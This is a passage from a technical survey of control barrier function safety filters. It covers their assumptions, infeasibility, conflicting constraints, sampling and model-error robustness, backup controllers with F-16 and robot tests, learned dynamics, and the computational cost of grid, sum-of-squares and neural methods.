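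*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) describes a recurring kind of paper that assumes h is a valid CBF, without checking, and then proves that the system is safe. The proof is correct, but showing that h is valid is the harder part. If no available input satisfies the CBF condition at some state, the quadratic program has no solution there, so the filter is undefined and the theorem does not apply.

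### What the invariance theorem assumes

Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, put finding a valid CBF first in their list of practical challenges. Written out in full, the guarantee needs all of the following, besides a correct model:

- At every state in the set, the actuators can deliver an input that satisfies the rate condition.
- If there are several barriers, a single input satisfies all of their conditions.
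- The controller is locally Lipschitz, and the gradient of h is non-zero on the boundary.
- The system starts inside the set.
- The controller updates its input continuously.

The one-dimensional examples with Nagumo's theorem showed how a trajectory can escape the set when the gradient vanishes or solutions are not unique. The requirement to start inside the set is easy to violate with a high-order barrier, because every function in the chain must start non-negative. For example, if the car with h = d and p₁ = p₂ = 1 starts 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s, then h = 10 but ν₁ = d − v = −10. If the brakes had unlimited strength and the filter applied exactly the braking its condition requires, the distance would be d(t) = (10 − 10t)e^(−t). The car would hit the wall after one second at 3.7 m/s, with the filter's condition satisfied throughout.

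*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes candidates that fail because of the set from those that fail because of how the set is described. If the set is not controlled invariant, as with the car's constraint set d ≥ 0, no continuously differentiable h for it can be valid. If the set is controlled invariant but the rate condition fails somewhere inside it, a different h or α may repair the filter.

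A cooling block of metal is an example of a repairable failure. Each minute the block loses 10% of its excess over room temperature, so it never falls below room temperature. If h is that excess and α(h) = 0.05h, the condition allows a loss of only 5% a minute. At an excess of 100 degrees, a heater would have to make up the other 5 degrees a minute. If the heater can supply only 1, the filter has no solution, even though the block would stay above room temperature without any heating. Choosing α(h) = 0.1h makes h valid because the condition then allows the full 10% loss.

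### Brakes that are too weak

With p₁ = 1, the car's high-order barrier can require braking at 20 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s². Its set, d ≥ v, also includes states from which the car cannot avoid a crash. For example, a car 24 m from the wall at 20 m/s is in the set, but even with full braking it hits the wall at 4 m/s.

Lowering p₁ makes the barrier valid at higher speeds but keeps the car farther from the wall. With p₁ = 0.4, the barrier is valid for speeds up to 20 m/s, but at that speed it keeps the car 50 m from the wall, twice the stopping distance.

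The car can stop safely even when the filter is infeasible. Suppose it starts 32 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with p₁ = p₂ = 1, and brakes fully. The required braking rises from 8 m/s², the car's limit, to 9 m/s² and falls back to 8 after one second. The quadratic program has no solution during that second, but the car still stops 7 m short of the wall. *On the Degree of Safety* reports the same effect in its own example.

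The car stays safe only if the software applies the brakes fully when the program returns no answer. Programmers have to write that rule separately, and it has to account for why there was no answer. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that many solvers stop on numerical criteria, which makes it hard to tell a failed computation from a state where the actuators are too weak. Its method finishes in a finite number of steps and determines directly whether a safe input exists.

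### Barriers that conflict

Two barrier functions can each be valid but impossible to satisfy at the same time. For example, a car with a wall ahead and a lorry close behind may have to brake at 6 m/s² or more to avoid hitting the wall, but at 4 m/s² or less to avoid being hit by the lorry.

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study an object on a line with position x₁, velocity x₂ and an acceleration u between −2 and 2. Two of its five safety constraints are

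h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≥ 0 and h₂ = x₁ − 3x₂ + 6 ≥ 0.

With α(h) = γh, the two rate conditions become

u ≥ −x₂ − γh₁ and u ≤ (x₂ + γh₂)/3.

At x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = −1.75, a gain of γ = 0.2 requires u ≥ 1.4 for the first barrier and u ≤ 0.33 for the second. The actuator can satisfy either one, but no input satisfies both. With γ = 0.4, the conditions are u ≥ 1.05 and u ≤ 1.25, which are compatible.

The general test works the same way. Mousavi and colleagues group the constraints that act on the same combination of inputs. Each group has a highest lower bound and a lowest upper bound, and a safe input exists if the actuators can reach a value between them. With several inputs, the actuators must be able to reach such values for all groups at once. In a linear system with flat-sided constraints, these bounds are made up of linear functions of the state, so checking the corners of a bounded set covers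 every state in it. In the example, this gives 7/19, or about 0.37, as the smallest common gain that works everywhere.

Raising the gain γ does not help at states where the barrier is zero. An earlier design of the same example allowed a larger set of states. At (2, −2.8), it required u ≥ 2.6, but the maximum input was 2. Raising γ from 1 to 4 would have fixed that state. However, the set also contained (2.5, −3.5), where h₁ = 0 and the condition is u ≥ 3.5 for any γ. When the test identifies such a state, the designer has to change the set. Mousavi and colleagues halved the first gain in the chain for the two position constraints, which excludes both states.

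They also simulated an aircraft with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. A filter that enforced only the first two let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. Their filter kept all three within limits using the same two controls. The proof covers the linear design model, not the nonlinear aircraft in the simulation.

### Systems that stay safe and get stuck

Even a valid filter can stop a system permanently. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) study where a filter creates new equilibria when the nominal controller alone would bring the system to its goal from anywhere. These *undesired equilibria* can lie only on the boundary of the safe set, at points where the filter's correction exactly cancels a nominal velocity that points out of the set. Changing α does not remove them, because α(h) is zero on the boundary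 for every α, and choosing another h for the same set does not move them either.

In the plane, a single bounded obstacle always creates at least one such point. If each point is either stable or a saddle, which attracts from some directions and repels in others, saddles outnumber stable points by exactly one. For example, if a robot can move in any direction and heads straight for its goal, a round pillar in the way creates one saddle, on the side of the pillar facing away from the goal. The robot gets stuck there only if it approaches exactly along the line through the pillar's centre and the goal, and a slight push frees it. A cup-shaped obstacle that opens towards the robot can add a stable point, which traps every robot that starts near enough.

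Sometimes the stuck states form a whole line. One example from Mestres and colleagues amounts to an object that must move right to reach its goal at 0, but whose rightward speed limit drops to zero between −2 and −1. Every position in that stretch is a resting point for every linear nominal controller that stabilises the unfiltered system. The filter checks only the current state, so it does not detect that the speed limit blocks the route to the goal.

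With three state variables, the system can also circle forever. In another of their examples, the unfiltered system always returns to the origin, and the failure set is a ball of radius 1 centred two units away. For every α, the filtered system again has an orbit, here of radius 0.92 on the far side of the ball. With two state variables, a large enough γ rules out such orbits, so every bounded trajectory settles at either the goal or a stuck point.

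### Systems that stay safe while something else grows

A barrier function says nothing about quantities that it does not contain. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, demonstrate the danger with three state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃.

The safety requirement is x₁ ≥ 0, and the filter uses a high-order barrier with gains 2 and 3. The nominal controller brings the system to rest for both a = −1 and a = 1. With the filter on and a = −1, x₃ settles at 3.75. With a = 1, the filter keeps x₁ non-negative, but x₃ grows without limit.

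The first gain in the chain makes the filter keep 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Since x₁ ≥ 0 as well, 3x₁ + x₂ cannot be negative, so ẋ₃ ≥ x₃ when a = 1. Once x₃ is positive, it grows at least exponentially, and no input that the filter accepts can stop it. In this simulation, the unfiltered controller would not have violated the safety requirement. The filter intervened only because x₁ was falling too fast towards zero, and that intervention caused the failure.

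Choi and colleagues derive conditions that prevent this, which they call *minimum-phase conditions* after a related idea in control theory. Roughly, the variables not determined by h and its derivatives must be able to settle even though the filter restricts the input to one side of a limit. For a linear system with one input, this is possible only if those variables settle by themselves. A second input that acts directly on x₃ can also solve the problem, as it did in their simulation. In a nonlinear example, the filter kept a pole on a cart within 60 degrees of upright while the cart drifted away. A controller designed to stop the drift succeeded with γ = 10 but not with γ = 2.

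The invariance theorem still holds, since it guarantees only that x₁ stays non-negative. If a large x₃ is harmful, the constraint set should include a limit on x₃. For a = 1, the difference x₃ − x₁ changes at the rate 3x₁ + x₃, which is at least x₃ − x₁ as long as x₁ ≥ 0. Every state with x₃ > x₁ is therefore outside the new viability kernel, whichever filter the designer uses. A designer who computed that kernel would find the problem before running the system. Mestres and colleagues prove that the problem can arise in any linear system with fewer inputs than state variables, because each such system has some safe set for which certain trajectories grow without bound under any controller that keeps the state in that set.

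### Computers that act in steps

The proofs assume that the controller updates its input continuously, but a computer sets an input and holds it until the next step. For example, a computer might use the valid barrier h = d − v²/16 with γ = 20 and act every tenth of a second. At 26 m and 20 m/s, h = 1, so the condition lets h fall at up to 20 m/s and requires no braking. If the car does not brake, a tenth of a second later it is at 24 m with h = −1, and a crash is unavoidable.

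Over one step, h is allowed to fall by about γ times the step length times its current value. If γ times the step length exceeds 1, as it does here, h can fall by more than the whole margin. With γ = 1, the filter brakes at 7.6 m/s² from the same state, and h is still 0.9 at the next step. A small γ makes such failures less likely but does not prove that they cannot happen.

*Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) restores the guarantee by requiring the condition to hold at every state the system could reach before the next step under any available input. This conservative requirement may rule out every input near the edge of the set, even though the system is still safe. The computer then needs a safe action determined in advance.

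### Backup controllers

The *backup set method* builds the filter around such an action. The engineer supplies a *backup controller* that respects the actuator limits and keeps a small subset of the constraint set, the *backup set*, forward invariant. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that finding such a set is often much easier than checking the whole constraint set.

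The filter simulates the backup controller from the current state over a horizon of T seconds. The state belongs to the enlarged safe set if the simulated trajectory avoids failure and ends in the backup set. The backup controller is a safe choice from any such state, so the enlarged set is controlled invariant within the actuator limits.

Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, illustrate the method with the system ẋ = x³ + u, where x must stay between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.75. The obvious candidate h = 1 − x² is not valid, because at x = 1 it requires u ≤ −1. The viability kernel runs from −0.91 to 0.79, the points where u at its limit balances x³. Their backup set covers only −0.22 to 0.22, but simulating the backup controller for four seconds enlarges it to within 0.01 of the kernel at both ends.

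They also give a method for constructing the backup set. The engineer picks a resting point inside the constraint set, designs a controller that makes the motion near that point linear and stable, and uses a Lyapunov function to find an invariant ellipsoid around the point. The ellipsoid must be small enough that the controller never reaches its limits inside it. Earlier work mostly relied on physical intuition and did not always check that the backup set was invariant.

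The method needs a horizon long enough for the backup manoeuvre to reach the backup set. If the car's backup controller brakes fully and its backup set contains only stationary cars, a two-second horizon excludes every speed above 16 m/s, even with the wall a kilometre away. But longer simulations take more computation and accumulate more model error. A poor backup manoeuvre also gives a small safe set, as gentle braking did for the car.

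The computer can check the simulated trajectory only at separate moments, so failure might occur between them. Singletary adds a margin to rule this out. If the checks are η seconds apart, every moment is within η/2 seconds of a check, so a margin of η/2 times the maximum rate of change of h is enough. For a car at up to 20 m/s, with h = d and checks every tenth of a second, the margin is 1 m.

The standard version of the filter also requires computing a matrix of sensitivities along the whole simulated trajectory, which describes how the trajectory would change if the current state changed slightly. Singletary computed these sensitivities in simulation for an industrial arm with six joints, whose state had 13 components including time. The backup controller pulled the arm into a narrow vertical tube out of a person's reach, and the filter ran 200 times per second on a desktop computer.

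*Predictive filters* replace the fixed manoeuvre with a plan. At each step they search for a sequence of inputs that starts close to the nominal input and brings the system to a backup set. If the model is exact, the rest of the previous plan remains available at the next step, so the filter always has a safe option. Such a filter can accept states from which one fixed manoeuvre would fail, but it must solve a larger optimisation problem at every step, and with nonlinear dynamics the search may fail to find a safe plan even when one exists. The set-based filter of Wabersich and colleagues avoids prediction by computing its invariant set in advance.

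### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, remove the need for sensitivities by blending two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_nom + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

h is the smallest margin along the simulated backup trajectory, including the margin by which the trajectory ends inside the backup set. β sets how early the filter intervenes. Far from the limits, λ is almost zero and the pilot has control. At the edge, λ = 1 and the backup controller, which keeps the set invariant, takes over completely. The blend needs no optimisation and no gradient of h, though it is not the smallest possible correction. A filter of this kind stopped a quadrotor with 13 state variables from over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence.

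In September 2024, they flew the filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The model had eight state variables, and the backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In 14 tests over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, the altitude had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed against both limits, but the aircraft crossed neither. λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the filter held the aircraft parallel to a virtual fence for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards it.

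The aircraft bobbed when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup controller. A steeper blend would have reduced the bobbing but also the pilot's authority. The filter also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. The g-force overshot its limits by fractions of a g, because the filter limited only the commanded g-force and the real actuators responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed.

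## The need for a model of the dynamics

Every method so far uses the dynamics f. Nagumo's test and barrier certificates evaluate ∇h·f(x), the safety value function depends on V(f(x, u)), a CBF filter evaluates ∇h·f + ∇h·g u, and a backup filter simulates f several seconds ahead. Often h also depends on the model. In the car's h = d − v²/16, the 16 is twice the assumed braking deceleration of 8 m/s². The F-16's model was only slightly wrong, but a larger error can void a guarantee completely.

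### What a wrong model costs

Suppose a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², but the filter's model still uses 8 m/s². At 25 m from the wall and 20 m/s, h = 0, so the state counts as safe and the filter commands full braking. It computes ḣ = −20 + 20·8/8 = 0, which satisfies the CBF condition, but the true value is −20 + 20·4/8 = −10 m/s. The car hits the wall at √(400 − 2·4·25) ≈ 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Just after braking starts, h turns negative and the check that h ≥ 0 fails, but the crash became unavoidable when the car was 50 m away.

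Braking earlier helps only partly. If the driver tries to hold 20 m/s, the filter with γ = 1, which tolerated a 6% shortfall in the brakes, again starts to brake at 45 m. On the wet road, the car still hits the wall at nearly 10 m/s.

### A known bound on the error

The simplest remedy treats the model error as a disturbance w of bounded size. If ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + w and w is never longer than w̄, the worst disturbance points straight down the slope of h, and the filter has to enforce

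∇h·f + ∇h·g u − ‖∇h‖·w̄ ≥ −α(h).

The Robotarium's robust filter works this way.

Tightening the condition may leave it without a solution. If water can reduce the car's braking by up to 4 m/s², the tightened condition for h = d − v²/16 requires a braking command of 12 m/s² on the boundary, but the brakes can provide only 8. The designer must also change the safe set by using h = d − v²/8, for which full braking is always enough. This doubles the distance the car must keep, even on a dry road.

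The designer must know the bound in advance. The proof does not cover ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², on which the car needs 200 m to stop.

### Accepting a slightly larger set

If the designer ignores the disturbance, a CBF filter often still limits the damage. Take a small robot that sets its own speed u towards a wall, with h = d. The CBF condition is u ≤ γd. If a sloping floor adds up to 0.1 m/s towards the wall, then

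ḋ ≥ −γd − 0.1,

so d can never fall below −0.1/γ. With γ = 1 the robot may end up 10 cm past the line, and with γ = 2 only 5 cm. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, give the general rule: if the error lowers ḣ by at most e, the set where h ≥ α⁻¹(−e) is forward invariant. For α(h) = γh this is h ≥ −e/γ. The set grows in proportion to the error, a property that *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) calls input-to-state safety. A designer who can't accept the extra 10 cm can draw the line 10 cm further from the wall.

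The result builds on the fact that CBF filters tend to push the state back towards the set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) proved that, for small enough disturbances, the slightly larger set also attracts states that start outside it. The robot can return to the set because it can reverse. The car can't recover once h is negative, so input-to-state safety doesn't protect it.

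Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, use a version that lets the designer control how much the set grows. The filter enforces

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh + ‖∇h·g‖²/ε,

where ε > 0 is a tuning parameter. A disturbance of size δ that adds to the input can lower ḣ by at most ‖∇h·g‖δ. For any number c, c²/ε − cδ is at least −εδ²/4, so the system keeps h ≥ −εδ²/(4γ). The filter itself doesn't contain δ. The designer needs δ only to work out what the filter guarantees.

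Alan and colleagues tested this on a class-8 truck without its trailer. The truck followed a vehicle that braked hard from 16 m/s, and h was the actual gap minus the required gap. In simulation, the ordinary CBF filter kept h non-negative. On the road it consistently failed, because the real brakes lagged behind the command, at worst by about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues therefore took δ = 4.5 m/s². They also let ε = ε₀e^(λh), so that the correction is strong near the vehicle ahead and weak further away. They ran each setting three times. Some of the results were:

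| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed lowest h | Measured lowest h | Extra following distance at 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 m | −0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.35 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

Five of the nine settings tested kept h non-negative. The guarantees are much weaker than the measured results. The required gap at a standstill is 2 m, so a guarantee of h ≥ −4.4 m doesn't rule out a collision. The road test clearly shows that the robust filter works better than the ordinary one, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

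### Learning the model

A fixed bound has to cover everything the designer doesn't know about the dynamics, but measurements can reduce this uncertainty. Wabersich and colleagues write the true dynamics as f + f_l + e, where f_l is a correction learned from data and e is the remaining error. The tightened condition then has to cover only e.

A common way to obtain both parts is a *Gaussian process*. It treats the unknown correction as a random function whose values at nearby states are similar. At every state it returns a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the measurements and grows away from them. If the correction doesn't depend on the input, the filter enforces

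∇h·(f + μ + g u) − β·Σᵢ |∂h/∂xᵢ|·σᵢ ≥ −α(h),

where β sets how many standard deviations to allow for. Suppose tests on the wet road give a braking strength of 4 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.15. With β = 2 the designer counts on 3.7 m/s², and the car needs 54 m at 20 m/s.

If the error bounds hold at all states at once with a probability of 99%, the system stays safe forever with at least that probability. Engineers often pick β so that the bound holds with 99% probability at each state separately, which is a weaker guarantee because a trajectory passes through many states. Wabersich and colleagues note that choosing β for the whole function usually requires prior knowledge, such as a limit on how fast the unknown function can change, and that the resulting β can be too cautious to use. A finite set of measurements can't establish such a limit, because the function could jump between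 two measured points.

The task is easier when engineers know the form of the equations and lack only some constants. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) simulates a quadrotor that is about 59% heavier than its model. A backup filter that used the wrong weight intervened late, and the quadrotor broke its altitude limit. A filter that estimated the constants in flight and allowed for the remaining error kept the quadrotor safe while the error bounds shrank.

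### Statistical bounds

*Conformal prediction* needs no assumption about how smooth the unknown function is. The engineer records n model errors, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the bound. With 99 recorded errors and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 95th error. The next error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it if it is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely.

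Exchangeability fails when the road gets wet after the recordings are made. The filter can also break it by steering the system into states that are rare in the recordings.

A bound for one step also says little about a long run. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, require that at each step, with probability at least 1 − δ,

h(x⁺) ≥ a·h(x), with a between 0 and 1.

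The system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. For δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, or two seconds in their simulation, this bound is only 12%. Guaranteeing 99% over the same two seconds requires δ ≈ 0.0005.

The safety margin the filter needs at that level depends on what the engineer knows about the disturbance. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance of h(x⁺) − a·h(x), the mean must be at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above zero, which is 3 for δ = 0.1 and about 45 for δ = 0.0005. If the engineer also knew that the quantity was Gaussian, 3.3 standard deviations would be enough for δ = 0.0005. The filter can instead pick an input that satisfies the condition for every disturbance in a recorded sample. This took 113 recordings for δ = 0.1 and would take about 22,000 for δ = 0.0005, because the number grows in proportion to 1/δ.

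Mestres and colleagues also tested their approach on a four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, crossing a slippery ramp that sloped sideways. The course was 3 m long and 1 m wide. With a filter that assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently slid out of the permitted strip. They recorded 5,000 steps on the course and built a new filter from the recorded disturbances, using an inequality that limits how far a sample average can lie from the true mean. With this filter, the robot stayed within the strip in four of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the recordings came from the same ramp as the test, which is the most favourable case for such a method.

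### Errors in the measured state

Even a perfect model can give wrong answers if the measured state is wrong. If the car's sensors can be off by 2 m in distance and 1 m/s in speed, the true speed may be 21 m/s when the measured speed is 20 m/s. The measured distance then has to be at least 2 + 21²/16 ≈ 29.6 m, whereas 25 m would be enough with exact sensors.

A *measurement-robust* CBF builds this margin into the filter's condition. With x̂ for the estimated state, the filter enforces

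∇h(x̂)·f(x̂) + ∇h(x̂)·g(x̂)u − ρ ≥ −α(h(x̂)),

where ρ covers the most that the terms can change between the estimate and any true state within the error bound. The designer must therefore know how large the estimation error can be. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, point out that a system with a valid ordinary CBF may have no measurement-robust one, especially when the error is large.

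Other filters look for a single input that is safe in every state the system might be in, and they can become indecisive. If a robot is heading for a pillar and can't tell which side of the centre line it is on, steering left is correct for some of the possible states and wrong for others. In simulations by Rober and colleagues, these filters got round an obstacle slowly or not at all. Their own filter takes the worst case only for the terms that don't contain the input, and uses the state estimate for the term that does. It can then check whether the chosen input is safe for every possible state. They also trained a neural network to supply a less cautious margin, but this removes the safety guarantee.

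The experimenters tested the learned version on a Go2 that had to pass two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the experimenters added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot stayed clear of the obstacles in seven of ten runs with an ordinary CBF filter and in all ten with the learned filter. The experimenters had set the error bound to cover both the drift and the added bias, so the test doesn't show what happens when the bound is too small.

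### People and adversaries

Filters usually treat other people as disturbances too. The truck's barrier assumed that the driver ahead would never brake harder than 10 m/s². In *VertexCBF* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately walked into the path of a mobile robot, and the robot's filter avoided a collision in all ten trials. In one trial, h dipped slightly below zero, which the paper attributes to differences between the model and the real robot.

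Tests can use a learned adversary to approximate the worst case. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) trained one to push a simulated four-legged robot with up to 50 N, choosing the direction and the point of contact. The robot stayed safe in 16% of trials without a filter and in all 50 trials with one. This is strong evidence that the filter works against that adversary, but a better adversary might find pushes that this one missed.

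Assuming the worst possible behavior from other agents can leave no safe operating envelope. Suppose a robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s, a person can run at 5 m/s, and any contact counts as failure. If the person may do anything, they can catch the robot from any distance in open space, so the viability kernel is empty. Road traffic has the same problem. An oncoming car that would pass 2 m to the side can cross that gap in 0.9 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². Braking wouldn't help, because the oncoming car can also hit a stationary one, so a filter built on this assumption would never let a car onto a two-lane road.

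Designers can avoid this problem by assuming that oncoming drivers stay in their lane, but the guarantee then depends on other people's behaviour. They can also narrow the definition of failure, for example to contact while the robot is still moving. If the robot brakes at 3 m/s², it stops from full speed in half a second, travelling about 0.4 m while a runner covers 2.5 m. It can therefore drive at full speed whenever nobody is within 2.9 m, but it has to move very slowly in a crowd.

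Both choices need a defensible limit on what people can do. A runner's top speed is measurable, but nobody has a comparable bound on how a whole society would respond to an AI system's actions.

### Collecting the data safely

One objection to learning the model from data is that it is circular, because collecting the data safely already requires a model. For example, engineers learn how a car brakes on a wet road by braking on one, but to do this safely near a wall they must already know the stopping distance. The most useful data also come from hard manoeuvres near the edge of the envelope, where errors in the model are most dangerous.

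Engineers usually start with a small set that is safe under very pessimistic assumptions. Suppose they are sure that the wet brakes deliver at least 2 m/s². The car can then stop from 20 m/s within 100 m, so they test the brakes from that distance. If the tests give the estimate above, 4 m/s² with a cautious value of 3.7, the required distance falls to 54 m and the next test can start closer. Wabersich and colleagues state the underlying theorem, that a set that is controlled invariant for a large range of errors remains so for any smaller range inside it. New data can therefore enlarge the envelope without making the old one unsafe, as long as the new error bounds are correct.

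In one reported example, a quadrotor learned to fly up and down in this way. Its safe set started small and grew in stages as the quadrotor collected data, until it could follow the whole reference path without hitting the ground.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to learned controllers. The method trains several models of the dynamics on the same data and treats differences between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. The filter must avoid both failure states and states where the predictions differ. With each round of data, the predictions match over a larger region and the filter becomes less restrictive. In simulations of a pole on a cart and a walking figure, this reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established methods. The method still needs some initial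 data and a definition of failure, and Eisele and colleagues say that safety carries over to the real system only where the model is accurate. Models trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction.

So the reply relies on prior knowledge to avoid the circularity. It fails if no starting set exists, as with a rocket on its first flight, which can't hover near the launch pad while engineers refine the model. It also fails if the data from inside the set provide too little information about the states just outside. If engineers know that the braking strength changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each extra metre per second, the value of 3.7 m/s² at 20 m/s implies at least 3.2 m/s² at 25 m/s, and 98 m is enough stopping distance for a test at that speed. Without such a limit, they can't tell how much distance the first test at 25 m/s needs. No such limit holds across a patch of ice,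 where the braking strength drops abruptly.

The dynamics may also change after engineers collect the data. When experimenters switched on a fan near the ground, the quadrotor met wind that was missing from its data, and its learned policy could fly it into the ground. It stayed safe when a second check compared the model's predictions with what was happening and kept the quadrotor away from the fan until it had a new model. Such a check works only if the mismatch shows up while a safe retreat is still possible. Computing the new safe set also takes time. In a later simulation with all ten of the quadrotor's state variables, each update took 207 seconds on average.

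## The need for few state variables

An update every 207 seconds is fast for a system with ten state variables. The standard method stores the safety value function V, the smallest future margin to failure under the best policy, at every point of a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10⁴ points and six need 10¹², which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Ten variables need 10²⁰ points, or 800 million terabytes. A computer that updated a billion points per second would take about 3,200 years to update each one once. Engineers call this exponential growth in grid points the *curse of dimensionality*.

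### How far grids reach

Grids typically work for up to five or six state variables, according to Derajić, and even small problems take seconds to minutes. Many machines have more variables. A robot arm usually needs at least two per joint, a position and a velocity (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). A six-joint arm therefore needs twelve variables and 10²⁴ grid points. If the solver also tries ten torques per joint, it must compare a million combinations at each point.

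A coarser grid saves memory but loses accuracy. With ten points per variable, a ten-variable grid has 10¹⁰ points and fits on a hard disk. But if the grid divides the speed of the car approaching the wall into steps of 3 m/s, the neighbouring points at 18 and 21 m/s have stopping distances of 20 m and 28 m, so the edge of the safe set is uncertain by about 7 m.

### Finding, proving and enforcing

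Finding a safe set, proving that it is safe, and enforcing it at run time are separate tasks, and the computation each requires grows at a different rate with the number of state variables.

Enforcement often takes little computation. A CBF filter evaluates h, its gradient and the dynamics only at the current state, and its quadratic program has one unknown per control input. If h is a neural network with two layers of 64 neurons, evaluating it takes about 5,000 multiplications for a system with 13 state variables and 6,700 for one with 40, and computing the gradient takes a similar number again. A small onboard computer can do this in well under a millisecond.

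A proof that h is a control barrier function has to cover every state where h ≥ 0, and finding h means searching through many candidates, most of which have no proof. In *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, Clark treats these two tasks separately for systems with polynomial dynamics. Given a set described by polynomial inequalities, Clark derives exact conditions under which some input can keep the state in the set, and checks them by sum-of-squares programming. To find such a set, Clark offers two heuristics: alternately improving the set and its proof, or starting from a linear approximation around an equilibrium.

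The filter runs just as fast whether or not h has been proved valid, so its speed is no evidence that the set it enforces is safe.

Backup filters avoid much of the work in the first two tasks. They simulate one manoeuvre from the current state, which takes far less computation than filling a grid, and the engineer has to prove only that the small backup set is invariant. If that set is an ellipsoid in 100 state variables, the symmetric matrix that describes its shape has 5,050 independent entries, while a grid would have 10²⁰⁰ points. However, backup filters often give a smaller safe set.

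### Sum-of-squares programming

Sum-of-squares programming works with the coefficients of polynomials instead of grid points. A polynomial of degree four has up to 126 coefficients in five variables, 210 in six and 330 in seven. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) rewrote the dynamics of two robots as polynomials, which added one variable for each robot and so increased the number of possible coefficients.

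For a fixed degree, the growth is polynomial but still steep. The software has to find a matrix Q with one row and one column for each monomial. If the monomials go up to degree four, Q has about 22,000 independent entries for six variables and 56 million for twenty. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, timed a sum-of-squares tool on three linear systems. The tool took 0.8 seconds with four variables, 7.7 with six and 67.8 with eight.

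Complicated safe sets also need higher-degree polynomials. For one system in *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026), raising the degree from two to four increased the number of parameters from 870 to 16,360, and the paper gives no running time for the larger problem. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) suggests restricting Q to matrices of a special form, which makes the problem easier to solve but rejects some valid certificates.

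An unknown model adds still more variables. In one formulation from *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025), a system with n state variables and m inputs leads to polynomials in n² + nm + 2n + m variables. With one input, that is 11 variables for a system with two state variables and 41 for a system with five. This formulation was intractable beyond two state variables, though the paper also shows a certificate for a five-variable system.

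### Neural approximations of the value function

In 2021 Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach, which represents V by a neural network and trains it to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. Because the method needs no grid, it can handle dozens of variables. However, a small error at the samples does not bound the error elsewhere, and where the network overestimates V, a state from which failure is unavoidable can appear safe.

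In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared DeepReach with three successors on a quadrotor with 13 state variables and a test system with 40. They simulated each learned controller from a million random starting states. A state counts as "false-safe" if the network classifies it as safe but the learned controller fails when started there. For the 40-variable system, whose true safe set they could compute from a formula, they also compared the predicted boundary with the true one on 100 two-dimensional slices. The table gives the results for each method's best learning rate.

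| Method | False-safe, 13 variables | False-safe, 40 variables | Slices with the wrong number of boundary curves, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 3.71% | 6.60% | 58% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 0.20% | 2.53% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.24% | 3.04% | 27% |

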